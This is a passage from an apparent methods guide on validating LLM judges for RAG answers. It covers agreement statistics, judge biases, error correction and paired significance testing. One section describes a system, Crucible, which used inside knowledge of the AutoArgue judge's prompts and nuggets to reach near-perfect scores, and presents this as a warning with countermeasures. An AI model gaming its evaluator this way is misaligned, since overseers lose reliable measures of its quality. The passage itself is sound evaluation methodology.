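| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Answer recall shows most clearly why overall preference is the wrong standard for a score that measures one quality. It matched overall preferences less often than guessing would, but it matched experts' ratings of completeness about 60% of the time.

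Citation precision didn't improve, probably because the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers and the judge assessed the same 80 claims. The judge agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. This consistent bias toward accepting claims is a problem for anyone relying on a single verdict, but it is fairly easy to correct in an average.

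The researchers conclude that an LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. Overall, the judge agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 57.3% of 75 pairs, but a gap that size could easily be chance. The two rounds also used different questions, and one of the six systems changed. For answer relevance, the judge agreed more with the deep experts. Experts then reviewed 151 disagreements with the judge about relevance, seeing its reasons where available. Both groups insisted on their own verdict only about one time in six. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to adopt the judge's view, and deep experts were more likely to call the matter subjective. Many of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been cases with no right answer.

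The benchmark's agreement with the experts, like the experts' agreement with each other, depended heavily on how different the systems were. The benchmark matched the experts on 83.7% of pairs when comparing the best and worst of three clearly different systems, but on only 43.4% when comparing the two strongest systems. A developer comparing two versions of one system is usually in the second situation, so high agreement on very different systems is weak evidence that the benchmark will judge those versions as experts would.

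Changing the judge model made less difference, with overall agreement staying between 51.5% and 57.1% across Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The models' scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so checking an answer with a second model adds much less than checking it with a second person.

### Why one system isn't enough

Companies often test a judge on the one system they have. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) reports such a test at the telecoms company Orange and explains why testing this way can mislead.

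Employees wrote 96 questions about 479 internal documents in French, with reference answers and the supporting text. For 15 of the questions, the answer wasn't in the documents. A RAG system using GPT-3.5 answered all 96, and two colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a single scale covering both accuracy and relevance. Their scores correlated at 0.85. Brabant then compared the average of their two scores with measures from four software libraries: Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik. The paper doesn't name the model used as the judge.

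RAGChecker's measures did very well, especially its recall, which measures how many of the reference answer's claims appear in the system's answer. Faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with the human scores, which isn't surprising because the people weren't rating faithfulness. METEOR, a 2005 measure based largely on matching words, did surprisingly well. It had a reference answer to compare with, which may matter more than how sophisticated the comparison is.

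RAGChecker's claim recall correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's scores for the answers, which is suspiciously high for a metric that evaluates only the retrieved passages. A simpler measure of whether the retriever had found the marked text correlated at only 0.35 with those scores. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly reflected how easy each question was.

To see how this could happen, imagine a "measure" that reads only the question and guesses how easy it is:

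| Question about walking apps | Ease score | System X, people | System Y, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many adults took part? | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Did pressure fall more with the app? | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| How far can the result be trusted? | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Do walking apps lower blood pressure? | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ease score has a correlation of 0.97 with people's scores for X and the same correlation with their scores for Y. Y gave the better answer every time, but the ease score can't show this because it doesn't depend on the answers. A real judge reads the answers, but if it also gives hard questions lower scores, a test on one system can't show how much of its agreement with people comes from answer quality and how much from question difficulty.

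The remedy is to have at least two systems answer the same questions and to compare scores within each question. With two systems, the evaluator counts how often the judge gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. With several, they can correlate the judge's scores with people's across the systems for each question and average the results. Brabant cites two studies in which this average distinguished between measures better than a correlation of the systems' overall scores did. Another quick check, from Narayanan, is to measure how much of the variation in a judge's scores comes from which system wrote the text. That share would be zero for the ease score. It was 40% for Qwen2.5-32B's scores of news summaries and 27% for the experts' scores, so a judge that passes this check separates the systems but may not separate them correctly.

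Brabant argues that a test on one system can at least rule out measures with a low correlation. This holds only if the people rated the quality the measure is meant to capture. The weak result for faithfulness scores is a good reason not to substitute them for correctness, but it doesn't show that they fail to measure faithfulness. With 96 questions, the correlations are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.79, and one of 0.3 from about 0.11 to 0.47.

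### Labels that favour one measure

Using several systems doesn't help if the human labels are built to suit one of the measures. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, present Q-CARE, which needs no reference answer. A model splits the question into sub-questions and the answer into claims, then calculates three scores for the answer:

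completeness = sub-questions that the answer fully covers / all sub-questions

conciseness = claims that bear on a covered sub-question / all claims

verifiableness = faithfulness, as Ragas defines it.

The question about the walking app has two sub-questions: whether pressure fell and how far to trust the result. If the model marks Answer A as covering only the first, completeness is 1/2, and conciseness is 3/6 because three of the six claims bear on that sub-question. If it counts the vague remark about dropouts as covering the second, both scores rise to 1. Verifiableness is 5/6 either way. Two of the three scores can therefore depend on one borderline decision.

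To test Q-CARE, Choi and colleagues took 320 questions from eight datasets, half with definite answers and half open-ended, and had eight language models answer each one. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the sub-questions and claims, three people to each item, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 to 0.89. All the automatic methods used the same judge, Qwen3-30B, from 2025. These are the correlations with the human scores:

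| Method | Completeness, definite | Completeness, open-ended | Support for claims, definite | Support for claims, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| RAGChecker | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Q-CARE | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Q-CARE did best throughout, but the comparison favored it. The workers judged sub-questions and claims that GPT-5 had produced by Q-CARE's method, and the researchers used Q-CARE's formulas to turn the verdicts into scores. RAGChecker defines completeness by a reference answer, so it was used here to predict something it isn't designed to measure. The workers may also have used AI, as Xu and Malkin suspected many people on Mechanical Turk of doing. Attention checks may have limited this, but if some of the labels came from chatbots, they would agree with one another and make an LLM judge look better than it is.

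A fairer test used human ratings from the MTRAG conversations, which are independent of Q-CARE. With a larger judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, Q-CARE's rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.62 to 0.73 for faithfulness and 0.37 to 0.68 for completeness across four document collections. It beat all six existing measures on three collections for faithfulness and on two for completeness, sometimes narrowly. Q-CARE is therefore a good option when there is no reference answer, though it is not clearly better than the alternatives.

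The choice of judge had a large and uneven effect, and a judge that assesses one quality well may assess another poorly. With Llama 3.1 8B, Q-CARE's correlation for completeness fell to 0.14 on definite questions and 0.11 on open-ended ones. GPT-5 mini matched Qwen3-30B on definite questions (0.51) but reached only 0.23 on open-ended ones, even though it did slightly better than Qwen on support for claims.

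### When nearly every claim is supported

High agreement can also come from having too few errors to disagree about. The test of *ragR*, a package that brings Ragas-style measures to the programming language R, used 30 questions on each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, both wrote and judged the answers. Two people independently judged the same 383 statements for faithfulness:

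| Document | People agree | Kappa between people | Judge and people agree | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 95% | 0.60 | 90% | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 95% | 0.62 | 93% | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 96% | 0.75 | 90% | 0.30 |

The researchers describe the judge's agreement as very strong and attribute the low kappas to the fact that nearly every statement was supported. That imbalance does lower kappa, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two people faced it too and still agreed with each other at kappas of 0.60 to 0.75. They mostly found the same unsupported statements, while the judge mostly flagged others.

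*ragR* also reports Gwet's AC1, which stays high when one label dominates, and the judge's was 0.89 to 0.93. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested judges on legal documents, recommends a weighted version of this measure for lopsided labels. AC1 is a fair summary of typical agreement, but it can be badly misleading when the rare label is the important one. If 6 of 100 claims are unsupported and a judge approves all 100, it agrees with people on 94 claims and has an AC1 of 0.94, but its kappa is 0 and it misses every unsupported claim.

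All 90 questions in the *ragR* test were answerable from the documents, and the answers were mostly good, so the test contained few errors for the judge to detect. Evaluators should therefore report, alongside any coefficient, the share of unsupported claims that the judge detects and the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects.

### The right average and the wrong comparison

The test closest to a research group's own situation comes from materials science. Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in materials science*, collected 300 papers on making graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. An expert wrote 20 questions, and three experts agreed on reference answers without looking at the collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, each answered the questions with and without retrieval. Nine specialists then scored the answers from 0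 to 10, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them.

Cho and colleagues compared these scores with three automatic ones. The first, Ragas's factual correctness, was set to measure what share of the reference answer's claims appeared in the answer. The other two were BERTScore and a score from a plain LLM judge that followed the same instructions as the specialists. Ragas and the plain judge both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

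| Scorer | Average score | Gain from retrieval, Gemini | Gain from retrieval, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 6.41 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Plain LLM judge | 6.00 | Below zero | Close to zero |
| Ragas | 3.76 | 0.52 | 1.03 |

The plain judge's average score was close to the human average, but its scores did not show the benefit of retrieval and even rated Gemini higher without it. Ragas scored the answers far too low but reproduced the gains from retrieval almost exactly, so it was the better tool for deciding whether retrieval was worth having. BERTScore averaged 5.89, but its scores were too close together to be much use for assessing any one answer.

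The near-perfect match on the gains is probably partly luck. Specialists' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so with 20 questions the standard error of a 0.55 gain could be as high as 0.6, though it would be smaller if the two answers to each question tended to get similar scores. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a good general impression is less likely to affect a count of facts against a reference than a mark out of ten.

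Specialist vocabulary caused a separate problem. On one question, the retriever found correct and relevant passages, but they scored zero on Ragas's retrieval measure because the judge failed to connect the technical terms. Domain experts should check a sample of the lowest-scoring results, since some of those scores will be the judge's mistakes.

### Why the results differ

Ragas looks good in the graphene study, mediocre in the study by Choi and colleagues, and poor in parts of the *ragR* study. Much of this variation arises because Ragas is a family of measures, and each study used different ones, with a different judge, for a different purpose.

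Whether an automatic measure uses a reference answer makes a big difference to how well it agrees with people. Oro, Granata and colleagues made an early comparison in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2024), using 100 questions about books and films. Ragas's answer correctness, which uses a reference, had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.79 with people's scores. Its answer relevance, which doesn't, had correlations of 0.15 to 0.48. But people were scoring correctness as well as relevance, which put answer relevance at a disadvantage.

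How well an automatic judge agrees with people also depends on the documents and the judge model. On 50 questions about Italian financial documents, Oro and colleagues found that the correlation between answer correctness scores and human judgments was 0.05 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge and 0.53 with GPT-4 Turbo. The same change made almost no difference on the books and films, so a test on easy material can fail to reveal a weak judge.

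*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) shows how unstable even one judge can be. These are agreement scores with people for completeness on three sets of summaries:

| Judge | SummEval | TL;DR | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

DeepSeek R1 was among the best judges on the first set but nearly useless on the second. A research group can use published validations to shortlist judges, but it still has to test them on its own documents.

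### Judges from late 2026

Most of the judges above are a year or more old, and newer models are much more capable. The best recent figure comes from *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Correlations were lower for weaker judges, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Judging a short research idea differs from checking an answer against documents, and agreement was lowest for soundness, the quality closest to accuracy.

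A comparison like this can also make the judge look better than it is. An average of three experts is less noisy than any one of them, so other scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. If pairs of experts correlate at 0.57, a fourth expert of the same kind should correlate at about 0.67 with the average of the first three. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the average, GPT-6 Astra was somewhat worse than another expert, not slightly better. The fair method is to compare the judge with each person separately and then average the results.

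Majority labels create a similar problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of LLM judges for text about software, found that when raters disagree, combining their labels often makes a judge appear to match or beat people. Evaluators should report agreement separately for items people agreed on and items they didn't.

Automatic judges agree more with people when the questions are narrow. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had experts in law and finance write yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether a response gives a particular fact. On 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each reached a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, who reached 0.59 with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. The form of the question probably helped these models a good deal, because GPT-5.4, which is newer than all of them, got a kappa of 0.14 when it graded the policy assistant's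 correctness on a three-point scale.

### Faults to look for

A judge can match people fairly well on average and still have habits that distort a particular comparison.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can influence its choice. An evaluator can test for this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times in 80 of 100 pairs, the evaluator can keep those verdicts and count the other 20 as ties. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, avoided the problem by scoring every answer in its own prompt. It also warns that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, citing two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to people's scores.

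Judges also tend to favour text from their own model, and perhaps any text of a familiar kind. This bias is hard to measure because the model's answers may really be better. Suppose a judge gives its own model's answers an average score of 4.5 and a rival's 4.0, while an unrelated judge gives them 4.4 and 4.1. The first judge's gap is 0.5 and the second's is 0.3, so only 0.2 looks like favouritism, assuming the second judge is neutral.

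*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) proposes a cleaner test for RAG. The researchers insert a statement that contradicts the source into an answer, and the judge has to find it by comparing the answer with the original passages. Because the researchers know where the error is, they can check whether the verdict is right. If a judge misses more of these errors in its own model's answers than other judges do in the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

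The easiest precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the generator. Where this isn't possible, it helps to have another judge score the same answers. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus both as a judge and as one of the systems under test, and had two independent judges rescore all 16,800 answers. For answers such as numbers, dates and names, it also compared the judge with simple matching rules. Overall accuracy was 0.473 according to the judge and 0.468 according to the rules. This close agreement is reassuring for short factual answers but can't be extended to explanations.

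A third fault is the halo effect, which GPT-4o seemed to show in Gienapp and colleagues' crowd study. People's scores can provide a baseline. For Narayanan's news summaries, crowdworkers' scores for different qualities correlated at 0.54 on average and experts' at 0.44. Some correlation is expected because good writers tend to do several things well. A more telling check is whether each of the judge's scores matches people's scores for that quality better than for any other. If the judge's clarity score correlates at 0.50 with people's clarity scores and at 0.55 with their accuracy scores, it isn't really measuring clarity. Damaged answers can then help to show which qualities the judge is confusing.

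### Systems tuned to the judge

A judge that passed every test last year can fail this year because developers have built systems around it. *Insider Knowledge* demonstrates this with a RAG system called Crucible, which makes its own list of nuggets for a request, looks for sentences that contain them, and assembles these into a report with citations. The researchers gave Crucible inside information about AutoArgue, the LLM judge that would score it. In one version, Crucible ran AutoArgue's prompts on each sentence and deleted the sentences that failed. In another, it received the exact nuggets that AutoArgue would look for. With this kind of help, it could get almost perfect scores.

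This can happen without anyone cheating. A developer may use the same model that the judge uses, copy a prompt from a published benchmark, or ask a model to list the facts a good answer needs. People wrote the nuggets in this test without any AI, and Crucible still predicted some of them. The overlap is likely to be greater when a model drafts the official list, as in AutoNuggetizer.

Some of the improvement can be real. *Insider Knowledge* describes an earlier experiment with UMBRELA, an LLM that judges how relevant passages are. Reordering search results by UMBRELA's labels gave people better results. But agreement between UMBRELA's ranking of systems and people's ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.89 to 0.63 once the systems used its labels. It was only 0.38 among the top ten systems, which were the ones people most wanted to compare.

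Evaluators should withhold the final nuggets and some of the questions from developers, and use a different model and prompt for the final test than for everyday tuning. People should also rate some answers from any system that suddenly scores much higher. If the judge's scores rise but people's ratings don't, the system has been overfitted to the test.

### Correcting a judge's errors

If people have labelled a random sample, evaluators can use it to correct the judge's averages. Suppose people and a judge check the same 200 claims:

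| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People find support (160) | 152 | 8 |
| People find no support (40) | 16 | 24 |

The judge approves 95% of the supported claims but also 40% of the unsupported ones. If t is the true share of supported claims in a larger set, the judge will approve

0.95t + 0.40(1 − t)

of them. Solving for t gives

t = (share approved − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40).

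Suppose the judge approves 84.0% of System X's claims and 89.5% of System Y's, and the corrected shares are 80% and 90%. The true gap is then 10 points, but the gap in the judge's scores is only 5.5. A judge that makes errors at the same rate for both systems understates the difference between them.

The precision of the correction depends on the sample. With 40 unsupported claims, the judge's true approval rate for such claims could be from about 26% to 55%, and that uncertainty alone puts System X's corrected score between 0.73 and 0.84. Adding more unsupported claims to the sample would narrow this range, while doubling the number of supported claims would hardly help.

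For scores on a scale, the evaluator can add the average difference between people and the judge:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (person's score − judge's score) in the sample.

In *Unjamming Deferrals* the difference for correctness was about −0.20. If GPT-5.4 gave another 1,000 answers of the same kind an average of 1.50, the corrected figure would be 1.30. The standard error is roughly

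√(variance of the judge's scores / N + variance of the differences / n),

where N is the number of answers that only the judge scored and n the number in the sample. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the differences one of 0.6. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.064. If people's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, using those 100 scores alone would give 0.080. The judge has helped, but less than a thousand extra scores might suggest. If its errors varied more than people's scores do, it would make the estimate worse.

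Both corrections assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the sample as on the other answers. Each system therefore needs its own sample, or at least a check that the judge isn't more lenient towards one of them. The disagreement over Elicit shows how wrong a judge can be about a particular system. Neither correction fixes the judge's verdicts on individual answers.

### A procedure

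For a research group comparing two systems, a workable test is to ask both the same 50 questions. At about six claims per answer, the 100 answers contain about 600 claims. If a tenth of those are unsupported, there are about 60 errors, enough to estimate the share of them that the judge detects to within about 12 percentage points.

1. Choose systems as close in quality as the ones you will need to compare, and have them answer the same questions. If errors are rare, plant some, but leave these out of the sample used for correction.
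2. Have two people label every answer separately. They shouldn't see each other's labels, the judge's labels or the names of the systems.
3. Take one quality at a time, and give the judge the same definition and the same source text as the people.
4. Calculate how far the two people agree before they discuss anything. Then calculate the judge's agreement with each of them by the same measure, and average the two results.
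5. For faithfulness, count the errors that the judge catches and the good claims that it rejects. For other qualities, count how often it prefers the same answer to a question as the people do.
6. Correct the judge's averages for each system, using a random sample of that system's answers.

Suppose the two people agree on 92% of claims and the judge agrees with each of them on 90%. Even with agreement this high, it is not safe to let the judge approve answers by itself if it catches only 33 of the 60 errors. It may still work well for comparing the two systems after correction. If the two people agree poorly with each other, the definition needs work before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault.

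The labelled answers are worth keeping private because the group will need them again to retest the judge. A retest is needed when the judge model changes, even to a new version under the same name, when its prompt changes, or when it has to score answers from a different kind of document or a system built in a new way. If only the judge or its prompt has changed, rescoring the old answers is enough and takes minutes. New kinds of documents and systems also need fresh human labels, because the old answers can't show how well the judge scores material unlike them.

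## Combining scores and comparing systems

An evaluator who has a reliable score for each quality still has to decide which answer or system is better. The usual shortcut is to combine the scores into one. For accuracy and completeness, a common choice is F1, which stays close to the lower of the two scores. Answer A has a claim precision of 5/6 (0.83) and a vital recall of 1/2 (0.50), so

F1 = 2 × 5/6 × 1/2 / (5/6 + 1/2) = 0.625.

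Answer B, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.25, gets an F1 of 0.40. A is well ahead on F1 because the false claim about a year-long benefit counts as only one of its six claims. F1 also doesn't show which of the two scores is low. An answer with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.83 would also get 0.625, even though half its claims would be unsupported.

### Averages, weights, minimums and profiles

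| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.67 | 0.63 | A gain in one quality makes up for an equal loss in the other |
| F1 | 0.625 | 0.40 | The lower score matters more |
| Weighted average, 75% accuracy | 0.75 | 0.81 | The evaluator knows how much accuracy is worth in completeness |
| No serious errors, then vital recall | Fails | 0.25 | No amount of completeness makes up for a serious error |
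| Profile with no total | 0.83 and 0.50, one serious error | 1.00 and 0.25, no serious errors | Whoever uses the scores will weigh them |

A plain average gives every score equal weight, which may not have been a deliberate choice. ScholarQA-CS2 averages four scores, two of which are about citations, so citations make up half of the total. Scores that vary more between systems also have more effect on the ranking. If every system scores between 0.93 and 0.97 for faithfulness but between 0.30 and 0.70 for completeness, the average ranks them almost entirely by completeness.

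Explicit weights are more transparent, but the result can depend on them. Answer A wins if accuracy has less than 60% of the weight, and Answer B wins if it has more. Murugaraj and colleagues offer a weighted blend of strict faithfulness, relevance, completeness and clarity, which averaged 0.40, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.70 respectively in their test of artificial answers. With equal weights, the total would be 0.40, but without clarity it would be only 0.30. Including clarity would therefore let good writing make up for some of the missing content, which readers of research rarely want.

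A minimum prevents this. Google DeepMind's FACTS test has one for relevance, and the RAGTIME track has one for citation support, which it applies to each nugget. For research answers, the minimum should be based on serious errors rather than the share of supported claims, because Answer A would pass a minimum share of 0.80 with its worst error intact. An evaluator can then report the percentage of answers that pass, and count failures as zero when averaging completeness so that a system can't raise its average by failing on the hard questions.

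Choi and colleagues report completeness, conciseness and verifiableness without combining them into a total score. They advise reading completeness and conciseness together, since padding can raise completeness. However, separate scores often don't produce a winner. If one answer is more complete and another is more accurate, someone still has to choose between them.

For most research uses, it seems best to rule out systems that fail a minimum standard on serious errors, then compare the rest using a profile of their separate scores. A total score is reasonable for narrowing 20 settings down to three, if someone looks at the separate scores before making the final choice.

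### When a preference is the better summary

Pairwise preference suits cases where nobody can say in advance how much clarity to give up for completeness, but a reader can easily tell which of two answers they prefer. It also suits open questions for which no list of facts would be fair. Han and colleagues' rule that truthfulness comes before helpfulness builds a minimum standard into the preference.

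Han and colleagues summarise the choices in two figures: the share of comparisons that a system wins against a human-written answer, and the share that it wins or ties. Both are necessary because the win rate alone doesn't distinguish ties from losses. A system that wins 40% of comparisons loses 20% if it ties another 40%, but loses 60% if it ties none. The strongest of their 2024 models won 41.3%.

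Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that comparing every system with the same reference saves work but loses information about particular pairs. Two systems might each beat the human answers 40% of the time, yet one might usually beat the other. To choose between those two, raters should compare them directly.

### Two systems on the same questions

The next table gives invented vital recall scores for two systems on ten questions, two from each of five papers. The first question is the one about the walking app. System X gave Answer A, and System Y gave Answer D from the section on coherence. Answer D omits only the number of adults.

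| Question | Paper | System X | System Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Average | | 0.500 | 0.675 | +0.175 |

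Much of the variation in each column comes from differences in question difficulty, since both systems scored lower on question 4 than on question 5. Subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision. Here the standard error of the difference is 0.124 if the evaluator treats the columns as separate tests, and 0.075 if they use the paired differences.

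The paired bootstrap turns these differences into an interval without assuming that they follow a normal curve:

1. Subtract System X's score from System Y's on each question.
2. Draw ten questions at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both systems.
3. Average the differences for the drawn questions.
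4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the averages. The values 2.5% from each end are the limits of the 95% interval.

The interval for the table runs from 0.025 to 0.300. If the score is an F1 calculated over all the answers together, step 3 has to recalculate it from the drawn questions, because it isn't an average of scores for individual answers.

With only ten questions, an interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence for System Y than it appears. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated right-or-wrong tests and found that both bootstrap and normal-curve intervals were too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal-curve intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

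A sign-flip test is a useful check, based on the assumption that if the systems were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes this test and tries every combination of signs when there are 12 or fewer questions. Ten differences have 1,024 combinations, and 94 of them give an average at least as far from zero as 0.175. The p-value is therefore 94/1,024, or about 0.09, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

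### Several questions from one paper

The two questions about each paper are also related. System Y did worse on both questions about paper 5, for example. The bootstrap should therefore draw five whole papers, keeping each paper's two questions together. This widens the interval to between −0.050 and 0.325, which includes zero. Flipping the signs of the five paper totals in all 32 combinations gives a p-value of 10/32 = 0.31. Even a system that won on all five papers would get 2/32 = 0.06, so this test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

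The effect of grouping depends on how alike the questions in a group are. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error in one reading comprehension test but raised it by only 10% in another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the ranking of the four models.

Resampling whole papers also fails when there are very few of them. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small 2024 model on 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still well short of 95%. In a test of coding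 tasks from only two software projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time.

Qiu uses earlier results to estimate r, the agreement between results on related questions, then multiplies the interval's width by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)r, the factor given in the section on choosing questions. This brought the intervals' coverage for single-attempt scores close to 95% in both tests. A research group can do the same with its previous evaluations, but spreading the questions over more papers is still better.

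### Repeated runs

The scores in the table would change if both systems answered again. Evaluators should run each system several times and average the scores for each question before comparing the systems. Treating five runs of ten questions as 50 different questions would make the interval far too narrow.

If each system answers n questions K times, the standard error of the average difference is

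√((variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n).

Suppose the true difference between two systems varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the measured difference on each question varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 questions, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.036 after one run and 0.024 after five. One run of 200 questions would give 0.025, but an expert would have to write and check another 100 questions. With only 100 questions, no number of runs can bring the standard error below 0.020.

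Wang measured these two sources of variation on many published tests and found that, in paired comparisons, variation between runs was usually the larger of the two. For a coding test of 164 questions and a typical pair of models, a difference had to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant with one run and no pairing. Pairing alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. Those tests were mostly mathematics and code, so the gain for RAG answers could be larger or smaller. Scoring the extra runs is cheap with an LLM judge but expensive with people.

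Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid the problem unless people will use the system at that setting, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Outputs also still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For a RAG system, each run should repeat the search as well as the writing.

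Repeated runs on the same questions don't measure how the systems would do on other questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions, and warns that two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. A group that asks the same 40 questions of every new report needs only the accuracy on those questions. Most evaluators want the accuracy on all similar questions, so their intervals have to account for the choice of test questions.

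### Testing many qualities at once

An evaluator who tests seven qualities at the 5% level has up to a 30% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two equally good systems, if the tests are independent. The chance is lower if the tests are related, but the problem remains. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation in which four equally good models took the same test. At least one of the six pairwise comparisons came out significant 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% threshold by six (the Bonferroni correction) lowered this to 4%.

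Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for completeness, 0.015 for faithfulness, 0.030 for citation support and 0.40 for clarity. The first three limits are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025, so the differences in completeness and faithfulness are significant but the one in citation support isn't.

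Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences count as significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six older models on 1,497 shared questions, and five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction but only three after. One of those three just missed the threshold under another reasonable analysis. The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the final report. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by choosing one main quality to compare before seeing any scores, then treating differences in the other qualities as leads for a later test.

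A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two systems are equal. If System Y's faithfulness is 0.02 lower, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.06, it could be as much as 0.10 lower. Anyone who wants a more complete system without losing much accuracy should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, such as 0.03, and adopt the new system only if the whole interval lies above −0.03.

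### Reading the pattern of scores

Separate scores can also suggest what to change:

| Pattern | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| High faithfulness, low completeness, facts present in the passages | The generator leaves things out | Have it list the parts of the question and answer each one |
| High faithfulness, low completeness, facts missing from the passages | The search is too narrow | Search separately for each part of the question |
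| High completeness, low faithfulness | The generator fills gaps from memory or overstates the evidence | Check each claim against the passages before showing the answer |
| High faithfulness, low correctness | The sources are wrong or out of date, or concern a different study | Check the documents and their dates |
| High faithfulness, low citation support | The claims are sound but the citations point to the wrong place | Cite each claim as the generator writes it, using shorter passages |
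| High completeness, low conciseness | The answer includes everything it can | Set a word limit |
| Good answers, but many refusals of answerable questions | The instruction to refuse is too strict | Allow a partial answer that names what is missing |

Answer B fits the first row, because p2 contains the dropouts and the 12-week limit. Murugaraj and colleagues check the passages and the answer against the same list of aspects drawn from the question, which makes this pattern easy to see. In their test, the passages covered 0.50 of the aspects on average and the answers only 0.12, so much of the loss came after retrieval. This was expected, because they had deliberately included partial, off-topic and invented answers, but the same comparison would work on real answers.

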